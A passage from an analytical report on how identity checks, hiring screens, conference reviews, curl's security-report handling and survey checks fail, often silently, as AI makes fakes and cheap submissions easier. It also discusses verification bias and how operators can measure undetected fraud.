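Most known cases involve human fraudsters who use AI tools. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated identity documents, opened accounts with them and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. In a case FATF describes, criminals mixed stolen identity details with their own to create hybrid identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. People chose the targets and took the money, using AI to make better fakes at lower cost.

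Evidence of agents acting alone is much weaker. FATF treats fully automated money laundering by AI agents as a potential risk. In one of its scenarios, human perpetrators run a scheme that uses agents to move money through hundreds of recruited people's accounts and deepfakes to handle the identity checks. FATF says it drew several of its scenarios from real cases but does not identify which ones or say how much the agents did unaided.

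An agent has no passport and no face, so a person or another program has to supply both. Agents may therefore matter more for running accounts after the identity check than for passing it. Monitoring is easier when criminals have to run every account themselves, and an agent could do much of that work.

NIST chose to address the attacks that AI can help with rather than treat AI as a separate type of threat. This makes sense for a forged passport, since the document check is the same whether a person or a program made the forgery. It suits monitoring less well, because an agent would change the number of accounts one criminal can run.

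### Failures that come to light and failures that do not

Banks have one advantage over survey researchers and universities because a false customer often costs somebody money. When a victim complains, a payment bounces or a borrower disappears, the bank looks at the account again. FinCEN's analysis of bank reports found that banks often spot AI-made documents after those documents have passed the first check. They find them when re-examining the papers a customer submitted at account opening, or when investigating accounts that look suspicious for other reasons, such as rapid transfers from a new account or many similar accounts acting together.

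A dormant account produces none of those signals. No money moves and nobody complains, so the bank has no reason to reopen the file. A bank may also mistake the cause of some losses. If a false customer never repays a loan, for example, the bank may record an ordinary bad debt unless it re-examines the application.

As a result, a bank can badly overestimate how well its checks work. For example, a bank might receive 10,000 fraudulent applications in a year, block 9,000 and later discover 300 of the 1,000 accounts that got through. It knows of 9,300 fraudulent applications, so it calculates that it blocked 97% of them, when the true figure is 90%. If the checks weaken until they block only 8,000, and the bank again discovers 30% of the accounts that get through, it calculates 93%, although the true figure has fallen to 80%.

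The bank does see the number of discovered accounts double from 300 to 600, but only after a delay, and only if fraudsters use the accounts. Re-examining a random sample of accounts, including dormant ones, would give a less biased estimate.

Monitoring also has to deal with fraud against genuine customers. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, which covers the year to August 2026, reports more fraud against existing accounts than new ones in banking and payments. This figure also comes from a vendor, and part of the gap could arise because victims report account fraud, while fraud using an invented identity has no real customer to report it.

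### What regulators require or advise

NIST's guidelines are unusually specific, though they are written for the online services of US federal agencies rather than for banks in general. Besides the error limits, they require identity services to look for signs that a picture did not come from a genuine camera and to check every submitted image for forgery. The services must test their forgery-detection software on known fakes and, on request, share the miss rates with organisations that rely on the services. Face matching may not perform more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for applicants overall.

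NIST also requires services to monitor whether their fraud checks still work, and recommends independent testing, such as authorised mock attacks. The requirement is hard to meet without such testing, because a service that reviews only the cases it flags would miss the fraud its checks let through.

FinCEN's 2024 alert gives banks warning signs and good practices. It recommends live audio or video checks but acknowledges that criminals may be able to generate the responses. One warning sign is repeated technical problems during a check, though an honest customer with a bad connection will have them too. FATF's publication, also advisory, describes measures such as combining active and passive liveness checks, and closer cooperation between banks, technology companies and the authorities.

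#### Electronic credentials

Another approach is to check a digital credential instead of a picture of a document. In September 2026, FinCEN and the US banking regulators confirmed that banks may accept state-issued mobile driving licences and similar government credentials, but are not required to. NCUA (2026), the regulator of credit unions, defines such a credential as data that the issuer has digitally signed and tied to a device, and that the holder unlocks with a PIN or a biometric.

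A convincing image no longer helps a forger, because the bank checks the signature instead. But as with personhood credentials, a genuine holder can still let another person or an agent use the device.

#### The European Union

The European Banking Authority's November 2022 guidelines cover remote checks with and without an employee present. When no employee takes part, the bank must use liveness detection and take the photo or video at the time of the check, according to the law firm Walkers (2022). According to PayTechLaw's *EBA’s Final Guidelines on Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions*, liveness detection is mandatory only in that situation. The guidelines therefore leave it to the employee on a video call to notice a fake.

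That trust now looks optimistic. FATF describes criminals who used deepfakes to pose as a firm's senior executives in a video conference and got its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. The officer was not checking identities or looking for fakes, but presumably knew the executives and was still fooled. A bank employee meets each applicant for the first time, so has no such familiarity to rely on. NIST is more cautious about video calls and requires staff to learn the signs of manipulated video and to make unpredictable requests during the conversation.

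New EU rules apply from 10 July 2027. In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers* explains that, under the draft standards, banks must first use electronic identification that meets EU security levels. They may use video only if such identification is unavailable or they cannot reasonably expect the customer to provide it, and they must be able to justify this to their supervisor. A video check must stop automatically if technical faults occur or the person's identity is in doubt. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority planned to send a revised draft to the European Commission in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*.

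Each EU country must also offer its residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and banks will in practice have to accept these wallets from December 2027. Because wallets are voluntary, banks must keep offering other ways to verify identity. This protects people without a wallet but also lets fraudsters keep trying the weaker methods. The new rules will reduce that risk only if supervisors check how often banks use the exception.

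### False identities in remote hiring

Employers who hire remotely use a shorter version of the same chain: they look at identity papers, check the applicant's background and hold a video interview, often without meeting the applicant in person. The interviewer is mainly judging ability, and may assume that the person on screen is the one named on the application.

The FBI warned in June 2022 of a rise in complaints about applicants using deepfakes and stolen personal data to apply for remote jobs. In some interviews, the lip movements of the person on camera did not match the voice.

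Court records show that people have used false identities to get remote jobs even without a deepfake. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers who posed as Americans. The US Department of Justice said the workers got remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept many of the companies' laptops in her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States.

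The Department of Justice's account of this fraud centres on stolen identities and an accomplice, not on AI. A stolen identity can pass a background check because the record belongs to a real person. AI could help an impostor in the interview by altering their face or voice or by suggesting answers, but this case involved human impostors, so it doesn't show whether AI agents can get hired on their own.

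Employers are also less likely than banks to discover the mistake by losing money. The $17 million comes to about $55,000 per company, which would look like ordinary pay. If the work is satisfactory, the employer has no obvious reason to ask who is doing it.

Fake job offers can supply stolen identities too. NIST gives the example of a person who sends identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer. Applicants therefore have good reason to be wary of an unfamiliar company that asks for a passport scan before the first interview. Employers can reduce the risk to both sides by asking for documents only after making an offer, and by checking them in person before giving a new employee access to sensitive systems. One trip is a modest burden for most people in an otherwise remote job, but employers would need an alternative for those who cannot travel.

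## Screens that rely on the effort of applying or submitting

An employer who interviews three people for a job has usually rejected dozens more based on their written applications. These applications worked as a screen, though nobody designed them as one, because a letter about a particular job took time to write. People with little interest in the job, or little chance of getting it, mostly sent a standard letter or none at all. Academic conferences and software projects benefited in the same way, because writing a research paper or reporting a security flaw took a lot of skilled work.

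This is costly signalling again: the effort is evidence of ability only while weak candidates find it too expensive. When many people compete for a job, a tailored letter is worth writing if

rise in the chance of winning the job × profit from the job > cost of writing the letter

If a cover letter raises the chance of winning a job from 2% to 5%, and the job would bring a profit of $100, the letter is worth $3 to the applicant. That is enough to justify writing it for a good programmer who needs $1 worth of time, but not for a weak one who needs $5 worth. If a language model can write it for a few cents, sending one is worthwhile for both, so the letter no longer helps to tell them apart.

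### Cover letters on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this argument with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers respond with a price and a short letter. It covers about 61,000 programming jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, and compares the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

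A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job. A letter that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores agreed with a person's at least as closely as two people's scores agreed with each other. Employers could not see how long workers spent on an application, but the platform's click records showed it.

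Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter, but the letters were still informative. A letter one standard deviation better than average, or about three points, raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Among the workers employers hired, each three-point improvement went with a rise of about five percentage points in the chance of completing the job with a five-star rating.

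In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a tool that writes the letter for them. Letters written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for letters written before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024, a letter one standard deviation better than average was worth only $14.85 to employers, and its score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The later sample contains only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted success almost as well as before, so careful workers were still applying, but their letters no longer stood out.

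#### Who gets hired without the signal

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data and simulated the same market without letters. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Able workers were hired less often partly because they tended to have higher costs and so could not compete on price alone.

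These figures come from a simulation in which the letters carry no information and AI changes nothing else. In reality, AI may also help weak programmers do better work, which would make hiring them less of a mistake.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which uses data from the same platform, is more reassuring. It also finds that AI made cover letters less informative, but that employers responded by relying more on workers' past jobs on the platform. Over six months, it finds no evidence of a change in wages or in how often employers and workers matched. But a stable match rate does not show whether employers hired the same kind of worker. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the worker characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, which would make past jobs a poor substitute for letters.

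Relying on past work also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. In the period after ChatGPT was released, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the platform.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters but did not get them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

#### What employers could notice

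| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 | Every employer |
| Share of jobs filled (earlier level = 100) | 100 | 97 | The platform |
| Share of jobs completed (earlier level = 100) | 100 | 99 | The platform |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star rating per extra point on the letter score | 1.7 percentage points | None | A researcher with the platform's records |

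An employer notices at once when the number of applications doubles. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes. It is much harder to notice that cover letters no longer predict performance. Even before the link disappeared, an employer would have needed several hundred hires to detect it reliably, and the average employer in the data posted fewer than two jobs.

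Employers started to discount letters soon after ChatGPT appeared. They had probably heard about it or used it themselves, since the completion rate gave them almost no warning. But they were still paying extra for good letters in 2024, when the letters no longer predicted a five-star rating.

### Papers submitted to conferences

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. Its public list for 2027 shows 1,665 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee considered 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable forecast, with possibly many more if it didn't introduce new rules. The total exceeded that forecast even with the new rules in place.

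The committee also reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. Machine learning was already growing quickly before AI could write papers, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources on AI in peer review, describes a dispute about how much AI raises researchers' output. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who seemed to have adopted AI produced 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the repository. Renault and colleagues then found similar increases in simulations where AI had no effect. This can happen because the method counts researchers as adopters from their first paper that looks AI-written, and researchers who are already writing more papers are more likely to have one.

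#### Low effort and low quality

Low effort no longer reliably means low quality. Feige says in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. But much of what AI systems produce is still poor. Wang and colleagues describe an AI system that wrote 166 complete machine-learning papers. Of the 140 that reviewers assessed, 11.4% reached an average score of six on a scale like ICLR's, and the overall average was 3.17.

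A committee can see the number of papers rise, but it takes much longer to learn whether its decisions have got worse. The survey cites Knight's analysis of 18,787 ICLR submissions, which found that acceptance had become a weaker predictor of a paper's later citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality and take years to accumulate.

#### The video requirement

STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it. Every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work, and STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should be 20 to 30 minutes long. AI may help with the slides, but an author must be visible and give the talk.

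The video is a sensible attempt to make submitting take effort again, mainly for people who do not understand their own papers. They must learn the proof before they can explain it, while someone who already understands it can do so fairly easily. But the presenter could read out an explanation written by AI. The video also does not directly test whether speakers can answer basic questions, which is the committee's worry, because nobody can interrupt a recording.

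Watching each video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch the videos, but it lets them reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This could penalise good researchers who speak English as a second language or have a speech impairment, although authors can ask for an exception. STOC plans to announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the rules work.

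### Security reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. It used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the technical evidence were all invented. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, and he and its other maintainers had to investigate such claims before they could dismiss them.

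On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the service it had used to receive reports. It returned to HackerOne in March but still did not pay for reports. The invented reports then almost stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that reports were arriving in April at about twice the 2025 rate. Around 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024.

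Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the chance of being paid for an invented report. But Stenberg mostly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The two changes came so close together that it's impossible to tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

This recovery would not follow from the signalling argument alone, because good reports became even easier to produce. Maintainers, however, can check a report, and AI tools often supply a demonstration that triggers the flaw. A real flaw matters regardless of who found it or how long they took. An employer, by contrast, reads a cover letter to learn about the writer, and the letter contains nothing the employer can test.

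Checking a report still takes people hours to days, by Stenberg's estimate. By May, curl was getting four to five times as many reports as in 2024, or more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 records about ten arriving each day for several days that month. At two hours each, ten reports would take 20 hours to check. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl cannot ignore AI-assisted reports, because that would leave its users exposed to real flaws.

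Since 26 October, the curl project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The risk is that attackers can also read about a flaw before curl fixes it, though the most serious flaws stay private.

### Costs to honest participants

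Safeguards in peer review also burden people who follow the rules. Wang and colleagues conclude that safeguards "redistribute risk and burden", and their best evidence for this concerns AI detectors. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, ran a detector on 969 position papers in 2026. The detector gave 28.2% of them the highest AI score when it scored whole documents but 12.7% when it scored 100-word passages, a difference of about 150 papers. In another study, commercial detectors classified some reviews as fully AI-written when the reviewers had only used AI to polish their text, as the rules allowed.

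The video rule also affects every author, including the many who understand their papers perfectly well. Huiberts (2026) says in *The STOC Video* that making a polished video of a paper takes her half a week. STOC doesn't ask for polish, but even at one working day each, 1,665 videos would take more than six years of full-time work in total.

Conferences could instead use AI to increase their reviewing capacity. AAAI-26 produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, without letting the AI recommend acceptance or rejection. That caution seems wise. In a study of 82 scientific papers, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human review on a combined measure of useful criticism, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. Dycke and Gurevych altered accepted papers so that the evidence no longer supported important claims, and the automated reviewers' scores changed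 no more than they did after superficial edits. Newer models may do better, but a conference should repeat this kind of test before letting a model reject papers.

### Fees, caps, interviews and paid trials

A fee can replace the effort that applying used to take. On Freelancer.com after ChatGPT, the average winning price was $108 and the average job attracted 63 applications, so an application brought in at most about $1.70 on average. A $2 fee would discourage the average applicant, while someone with four times the usual chance would probably still apply. But a fee favors applicants with more confidence and money, as well as those with more ability. About 30% of the workers who applied were in India, where $2 is a bigger expense than in the United States. Fees suit curl even less, because someone who has found a serious flaw owes the project nothing and may not report it if they have to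 pay.

Caps on submissions per author don't favour people with money, and they encourage authors to choose their best work. They do little to limit growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each. ICLR limits authors to 20 papers, which fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the previous year. It also limits each author to one paper that has no author who has published at a major conference in the field. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those had an author with several such papers. The second limit would therefore have affected at most about 8% of submissions.

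ICLR acknowledges that its caps may hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. The caps also give newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who contributed nothing to the paper. If authors are still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR rejects their excess papers at random, which can remove a good paper and leave a bad one.

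The curl project now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. This limit is gentler because a contributor can send another proposal as soon as the project has dealt with one, but it still slows down a skilled volunteer who has several good fixes ready.

Interviews let an employer ask follow-up questions, but they take too long to replace the written application. Fifteen minutes with each of 63 applicants would take nearly 16 hours, for a job worth about $108. The employer still has to choose whom to interview, and if that choice depends on the letters, the original problem remains. Interviews also disadvantage people who are nervous or live in distant time zones, and they do not reliably expose an impostor.

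A paid trial comes closest to measuring what the employer wants, because the applicant does a small part of the real job. Freelancer.com lets employers divide a job into stages and pay for each one, so the first stage could serve as a trial. For a short programming job, it may not matter whether the worker uses AI, as long as the program works. It matters more if the employer wants someone who can maintain the program later or explain it to a customer.

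Paying three people $15 each for a trial would add $45 to a $108 job, or $30 if the winner's trial counts towards the work. Employers will therefore offer trials to only a few applicants and may again favour those with a record on the platform. Payment makes trials fairer to people who cannot afford to work for nothing, but someone with a full-time job or young children may still lack the time. Reserving one trial for a randomly chosen newcomer would at least give people without a record a chance to show what they can do.

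## Why some screens fail without anyone noticing

Curl's maintainers noticed the many reports of invented security flaws because they had to investigate each one themselves. A researcher whose survey fills up with AI agents gets no such warning. The flag rate, often the only figure the researcher checks, may even fall, which makes the data look better.

### How the flag rate can fall while cheating rises

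Suppose a screen checks 5,000 entries a year. In the first year, 500 of them come from human cheats. The screen catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest entries. In the second year, 250 entries come from human cheats and 750 come from AI agents. The screen still catches 80% of the human cheats but only 5% of the agents.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from human cheats | 500 | 250 |
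| Entries from AI agents | 0 | 750 |
| Honest entries | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| Human cheats flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Agents flagged | 0 | about 38 |
| Honest entries flagged | 45 | 40 |
| **Flag rate** | **8.9%** | **about 5.6%** |
| **Prevalence** | **10%** | **20%** |
| Unacceptable entries that got through | 100 | about 762 |

Prevalence has doubled, and more than seven times as many unacceptable entries get through the screen. Yet the flag rate has fallen by more than a third, so the operator could easily conclude that the screen is deterring cheats.

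A detection rate of 5% is realistic. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one whole group of tests caught fewer than 5% of agents, and in Roundtable's comparison, hCaptcha and Turnstile caught at most 16%. In the exam study by Scarfe and colleagues, markers flagged 6% of the AI submissions.

The identity that links the flag rate to prevalence can also take this form:

flag rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × (detection rate − false-positive rate)

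The detection rate is an average over all unacceptable entries, so it depends on the mix of human cheats and agents. It dropped from 80% to about 24% because agents came to outnumber human cheats by three to one. Prevalence doubled, but the difference in brackets shrank from 79 percentage points to about 23, so their product fell. In this example, if prevalence doubles and the average detection rate drops below 40.5%, the flag rate falls.

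The correction in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does not help an operator who still uses the old detection rate of 80%, because it then puts prevalence in the second year at 5.8% when the true figure is 20%.

Reviewing the flagged entries by hand would not reveal much either. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives a formula that amounts to

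share of flags that are correct = prevalence × detection rate ÷ flag rate

This share falls only from 90% to 86%. The important change is among the accepted entries, where the unacceptable share rises from 2% to 16%. To calculate that figure, the operator would need to know which accepted entries were unacceptable.

Attention checks are an extreme case because honest people fail them more often than agents do, so a sample looks better as agents replace people. If 7% of people and 0.2% of agents fail a check, as in two of the studies described earlier, the flag rate is 7% in a sample with no agents, 5% with 30% agents, and 3.6% with 50% agents.

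Public-health staff had a similar problem with software that alerted them to unusual disease data. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that on days with few alerts, staff could not tell whether conditions were calm or the system was badly calibrated, and this made them less inclined to use it.

### Verification bias

A medical test can look better than it is when doctors follow up mainly the patients who test positive. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

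*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

But 360 people with normal scans never had a biopsy. If the 40 who did are typical, about 50 of the 400 have cancer. By the same reasoning, so do about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans. The scan's detection rate is then

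67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The true rate may be somewhat higher, since people who have a biopsy despite a normal scan often have some other reason for concern. The estimate also depends heavily on the five cancers that the scan missed. If the biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the estimate would be 77%, and if they had found eight, it would be 45%. Such corrections therefore become unreliable when a study finds few missed cases.

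If an operator investigates every flagged entry and no accepted ones, every confirmed cheat is one the screen caught. The calculated detection rate is therefore 100%, and the operator has no data to correct it. In the example of the 5,000 entries, the rate would be 100% in both years.

Researchers often make this mistake without realising it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Outside medicine, *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises two studies of how well police officers judge whether someone has taken drugs, because only people who failed the officers' evaluation received a toxicology test.

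A related error arises when flagged and accepted cases get different checks. A bank might investigate flagged applicants closely and count everyone else as honest unless something goes wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that giving positive cases the better check makes a test look more accurate for both sick and healthy patients.

#### When the truth arrives only for accepted cases

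Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem's formal treatment to a 2017 paper and connects it with verification bias. In both cases, an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees.

Lenders and employers don't see how the people they turn away would have done. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a lender sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees job performance only after hiring someone. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same problem in payment fraud, where a company eventually learns whether a payment it accepted was fraudulent but never learns this about the payments it blocked.

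A lender can discover the bad borrowers it accepted but not the good ones it rejected. A survey researcher who reviews only flagged responses may find honest people flagged by mistake, but not the agents the screen missed. A drop in the detection rate is therefore much easier to overlook in surveys than in lending.

### Measuring fraud that nobody has detected

Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor, studied how American health insurers tried to control fraud. In *Fraud Control in the Health Care Industry* (Sparrow, 1998), he calls most white-collar fraud "non-self-revealing", meaning that if nobody detects it around the time it happens, it will probably stay hidden forever. Organisations then mistake the fraud they have detected for all the fraud there is. A rise or fall in detected cases could reflect a change in the amount of fraud or in how well the organisation detects it.

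Insurers designed their automated checks for honest doctors who made billing errors. Criminals could pass by filling in false claims correctly, and Sparrow thought competent ones probably studied the rules more carefully than most honest providers did. Similarly, an AI agent's answers to attention checks are tidier than a person's. Even crude fraud got past the insurers' checks. A California pharmacist kept collecting payments from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, although several of the patients were supposedly receiving more than 20 prescriptions a day.

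Between 1996 and 2002, the US government tried to measure the problem by auditing random samples of claims already paid by Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. This avoided verification bias because the auditors looked at claims that had passed the checks. The first audit found that 14% of spending was overpayment. Later audits found 6% to 7%, and the Clinton administration said it had halved the problem.

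The audits had a different flaw, which Sparrow (2009) explained to a Senate committee in *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*. The auditors worked from their desks, did not contact most patients and assumed that the medical records were truthful. They could find a missing document but would usually accept a treatment that never happened if its paperwork was complete. The falling figures may have reflected fewer errors and been a poor measure of fraud.

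A survey researcher could repeat this mistake by rereading a random sample of accepted responses to see whether they make sense. Agents' answers make sense, so the sample would look fine however many agents it contained. A random sample helps only if the researcher checks it against evidence that an agent cannot easily supply.

Sparrow also used impossible claims to reason about how large a fraud might be. Between 2000 and 2007, Medicare paid at least $60 million for services and equipment that dead doctors had supposedly ordered. If 1% of the names on a fraudster's list belong to dead people, the whole fraud is about 100 times as large as the impossible part. Sparrow assumed the 1% and acknowledged having no data on the true size of these schemes. Still, the impossible claims gave investigators a place to start looking for the rest.

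Organisations often answer such concerns by listing their controls. CommonWealth's *Is fraud a hidden factor in the rise of health costs?* quotes Sparrow as replying, "Why not measure it, just to be sure?"

### What tells an operator that a screen has failed

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 public incidents in which measurements of AI systems went wrong. In 19 of them no alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because the collection cannot include failures that nobody found. None of the infrastructure failures in the collection was silent, presumably because a system that stops working sets off ordinary error alerts. A screen that wrongly accepts an AI agent is still working normally in the technical sense, so it doesn't set off those alerts.

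Whether an institution notices that its screen has failed depends mostly on whether it later learns the truth about the cases it accepted. When a borrower stops paying, the bank has a reason to recheck the application. But a false survey answer stays in the data, and nothing later contradicts it.

It may also take a long time to find out who cheated. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real card-fraud system in which only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, but about two-thirds of the accounts had four more transactions on the day of the first fraud. The delay can be much longer for a degree course, where several years of students may graduate before an employer notices that they lack a skill.

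A jump in volume gives an earlier warning, but only if people can enter as often as they like. A researcher who orders 1,000 responses gets 1,000 whether they come from people or agents, and a university course has the same number of essays to mark whoever wrote them.

Complaints help only if the people harmed by a missed case know about it and have a reason to speak up. Insurers used to count on patients to report false claims, because many received statements of the treatments billed in their names. Sparrow found that this seldom worked, because some patients never got a statement, others could not understand it, and few had any money at stake. Card customers have money at stake, but *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some still rarely check their statements. People misled by a contaminated survey don't receive a similar record that they could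 check.

Two other things can falsely reassure the operator. If the screen still catches human cheats, its log fills up with real successes. If agents do better than honest people on whatever the institution measures, the quality figures rise as more agents get through.

### How the screens compare

The table applies these tests to the screens in the earlier sections. The last column is a judgement about how someone would most likely notice a fall in the detection rate, if at all.

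| Screen | Truth about accepted cases | Jump in volume | Complaints about missed cases | Still catches old offenders | Agents look better than honest people | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and consistency checks in surveys | Almost never | No | No | Yes | Yes | Quiet |
| CAPTCHA puzzles | When an account does harm | Often | Yes, about spam or fraud | Yes | On some puzzles | Visible for mass abuse, quiet for single accounts |
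| Hidden bot scores | When an account does harm | Often | Yes, about spam or fraud | Usually | Unknown | Visible for mass abuse, quiet for single accounts |
| Logins and activity records in online courses | Rarely, in a later supervised exam | No | Rarely | Yes | Often, in grades | Quiet |
| Remote proctoring | Rarely | No | Sometimes, from other candidates | Doubtful | Possibly, in grades | Mostly quiet |
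| Text matching | Almost never | No | No | Yes | Yes | Quiet |
| AI-writing detectors | Almost never | No | Rarely | Yes, for unedited AI text | Unknown | Quiet |
| Bank identity checks | Often, after days to months | Possibly | Yes, from fraud victims | Varies by product | Unknown | Visible for active accounts, quiet for dormant ones |
| Identity checks and interviews in remote hiring | If the work or conduct raises doubts | Possibly | Rarely | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly quiet |
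| Cover letters | For the few people hired | Yes | No | Much less than before | Yes | Visible flood, quiet loss of information |
| Conference submissions | After years | Yes | From overworked reviewers | Unknown | Sometimes | Visible flood, quiet decline in decisions |
| Security reports | Within hours or days | Yes | The maintainers bear the cost themselves | Yes | No | Visible |

Survey researchers get little warning when their checks fail. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved payment for AI-assisted submissions almost exactly as often as for others, so payment decisions gave no sign of a problem. In election polling, the vote count soon shows whether a poll was right, but a pollster who misses by two points has little reason to suspect agents in particular, because polls miss for many reasons, such as late changes of mind and poor estimates of who will vote.

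Text-matching software also fails unnoticed when students submit newly written AI text. An author whose work a student had copied could recognise it and complain, but here no author has been copied. The software still catches students who still copy, so its reports show no sign of a problem.

It is less clear whether failures in online courses go unnoticed, because a later supervised exam can expose a student who delegated the coursework. If many students average 90% in coursework and 45% in the exam, something is wrong. The university will learn this only if it holds such an exam and compares the two sets of marks, which it could do fairly easily. Even then, a low exam mark doesn't prove that a particular student cheated, because an honest student may also do badly under exam pressure.

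A testing body that uses remote proctoring may notice organised cheating and still miss most of the cheats. Two large testing bodies noticed enough cheating to move most candidates to test centres, so remote proctoring arguably belongs with the screens whose failures are visible. But part of the evidence, such as the sale of cheating services for the LSAT, came from outside the camera checks. A single candidate who gets help from an AI model leaves no such evidence.

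Universities hear about the false positives of AI-writing detectors but little about the misses, because honest students who are flagged often object, while students who escape detection do not. A university might respond to the complaints by raising the threshold for flagging. This is reasonable, but it lowers the detection rate further, again without any visible sign.

When CAPTCHAs and hidden scores fail, the website sometimes notices and sometimes doesn't. If someone opens 10,000 accounts to post spam, they will soon annoy other users and the website will find out, but if an agent opens one account and behaves quietly, the website's owner has no reason to investigate.

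Banks get more warning than most operators, but mainly about accounts that fraudsters go on to use. Employers get less, because an impostor who does the job well gives them little reason to ask questions.

Cover letters and conference papers are the hardest entries to classify. Their failures count as partly visible because people notice when applications or submissions double. But the volume does not show whether the screen still separates good work from bad. Employers on Freelancer.com saw the increase at once but kept paying extra for letters that were no longer informative.

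Security reports are the clearest visible case, because the maintainers find out whether each claim is true.

### Screens that nobody is attacking

An operator might object that a weak screen does no harm if nobody exploits it, and for surveys there is good evidence to support that objection. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* argues that showing what an agent can do does not show that people are using agents on survey platforms. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use. Prolific has an interest in saying so, but the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined also showed AI help in only 1% of submissions.

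The harm depends on capability and prevalence together:

share of entries wrongly accepted = prevalence × (1 − detection rate)

If 1% of entries come from agents and the screen catches 5% of those, just under 1% of all entries are from agents that got through. Replacing the screen could easily do more harm than good. In a survey with 1,000 entries, a new check that caught every agent but wrongly flagged 2% of people would remove 10 agents and about 20 people.

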